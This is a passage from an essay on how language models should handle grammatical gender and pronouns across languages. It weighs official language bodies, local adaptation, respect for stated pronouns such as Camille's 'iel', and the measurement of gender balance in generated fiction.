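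Official bodies are easier to consult, but they can change their minds, as the Swedish council did within a year. They can also disagree with the people they advise. The German speakers in the 42-language study disagreed among themselves, and a majority vote among ten people will nearly always leave out nonbinary speakers. The people a reform is meant to help may also disagree. According to Gustafsson Sendén and colleagues, some Swedish feminists supported "hen", while others feared it would make women less visible.

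It makes sense to let different people decide for different texts. Camille has the best claim to decide how a profile refers to Camille, even if most people in Quebec prefer something else. For a public notice, the readers' views should count for more, including the views of readers the usual wording leaves out.

Local adaptation can entrench inequality, and the risk is greatest when a model adopts local assumptions about people as well as local wording. A Hindi text can sound natural to Indian readers without making 84% of its protagonists men. Adapting only the wording is safer, but if a local rule keeps the masculine generic because an authority prefers it, readers will probably still think of men first.

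### A fixed principle with local wording

A mixed design has one global principle, that the model should not guess a real person's gender and should respect the pronouns someone has stated. How the model does this depends on the language, the setting and the user.

The revised German guardrail from the 42-language study comes close to this. Besides its rule on the gender star, it instructs the model to use a real person's preferred pronouns and recommends neutral nouns with endings such as "-kraft" and "-personal". A Turkish or Polish version would apply the same principle with a different list of forms.

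The model refers to the doctor as "they" and keeps "Mitarbeiter\*innen" in the manager's email, unless a binding rule forbids the star. For Camille, it writes "iel" and tells the journalist that the notes use "il". If the publisher excludes neopronouns, the model can repeat Camille's name and choose words like "artiste". This is second best because it omits the pronoun Camille asked for, but it avoids calling Camille a man.

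The design settles several of the disputes above. Anna remains "she", so the objection that neutral wording erases trans women's pronouns no longer applies. Users can choose the style but can't decide another person's gender, and a survey that links doctors with men doesn't justify calling a particular doctor "he".

The principle leaves open whether "he" for Michael is a guess or a reasonable inference from the name. It also doesn't cover groups. The Real Academia Española would deny that using a masculine plural means guessing anyone's gender, while the reading experiments suggest that it still brings men to mind. Developers would still have to decide who writes the local rules and how often to review them.

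Fiction also needs its own rule. A cook in a film script isn't a real person, so the model can't guess the cook's gender wrongly, and a male cook is fine in any one script. Bias appears only across thousands of scripts, so a developer has to measure the overall gender balance and choose a target for it.

People who reject nonbinary identities will object that respecting stated pronouns takes a side. They are right, because the principle depends on the argument that misgendering harms people, and adapting the wording locally cannot settle that disagreement.
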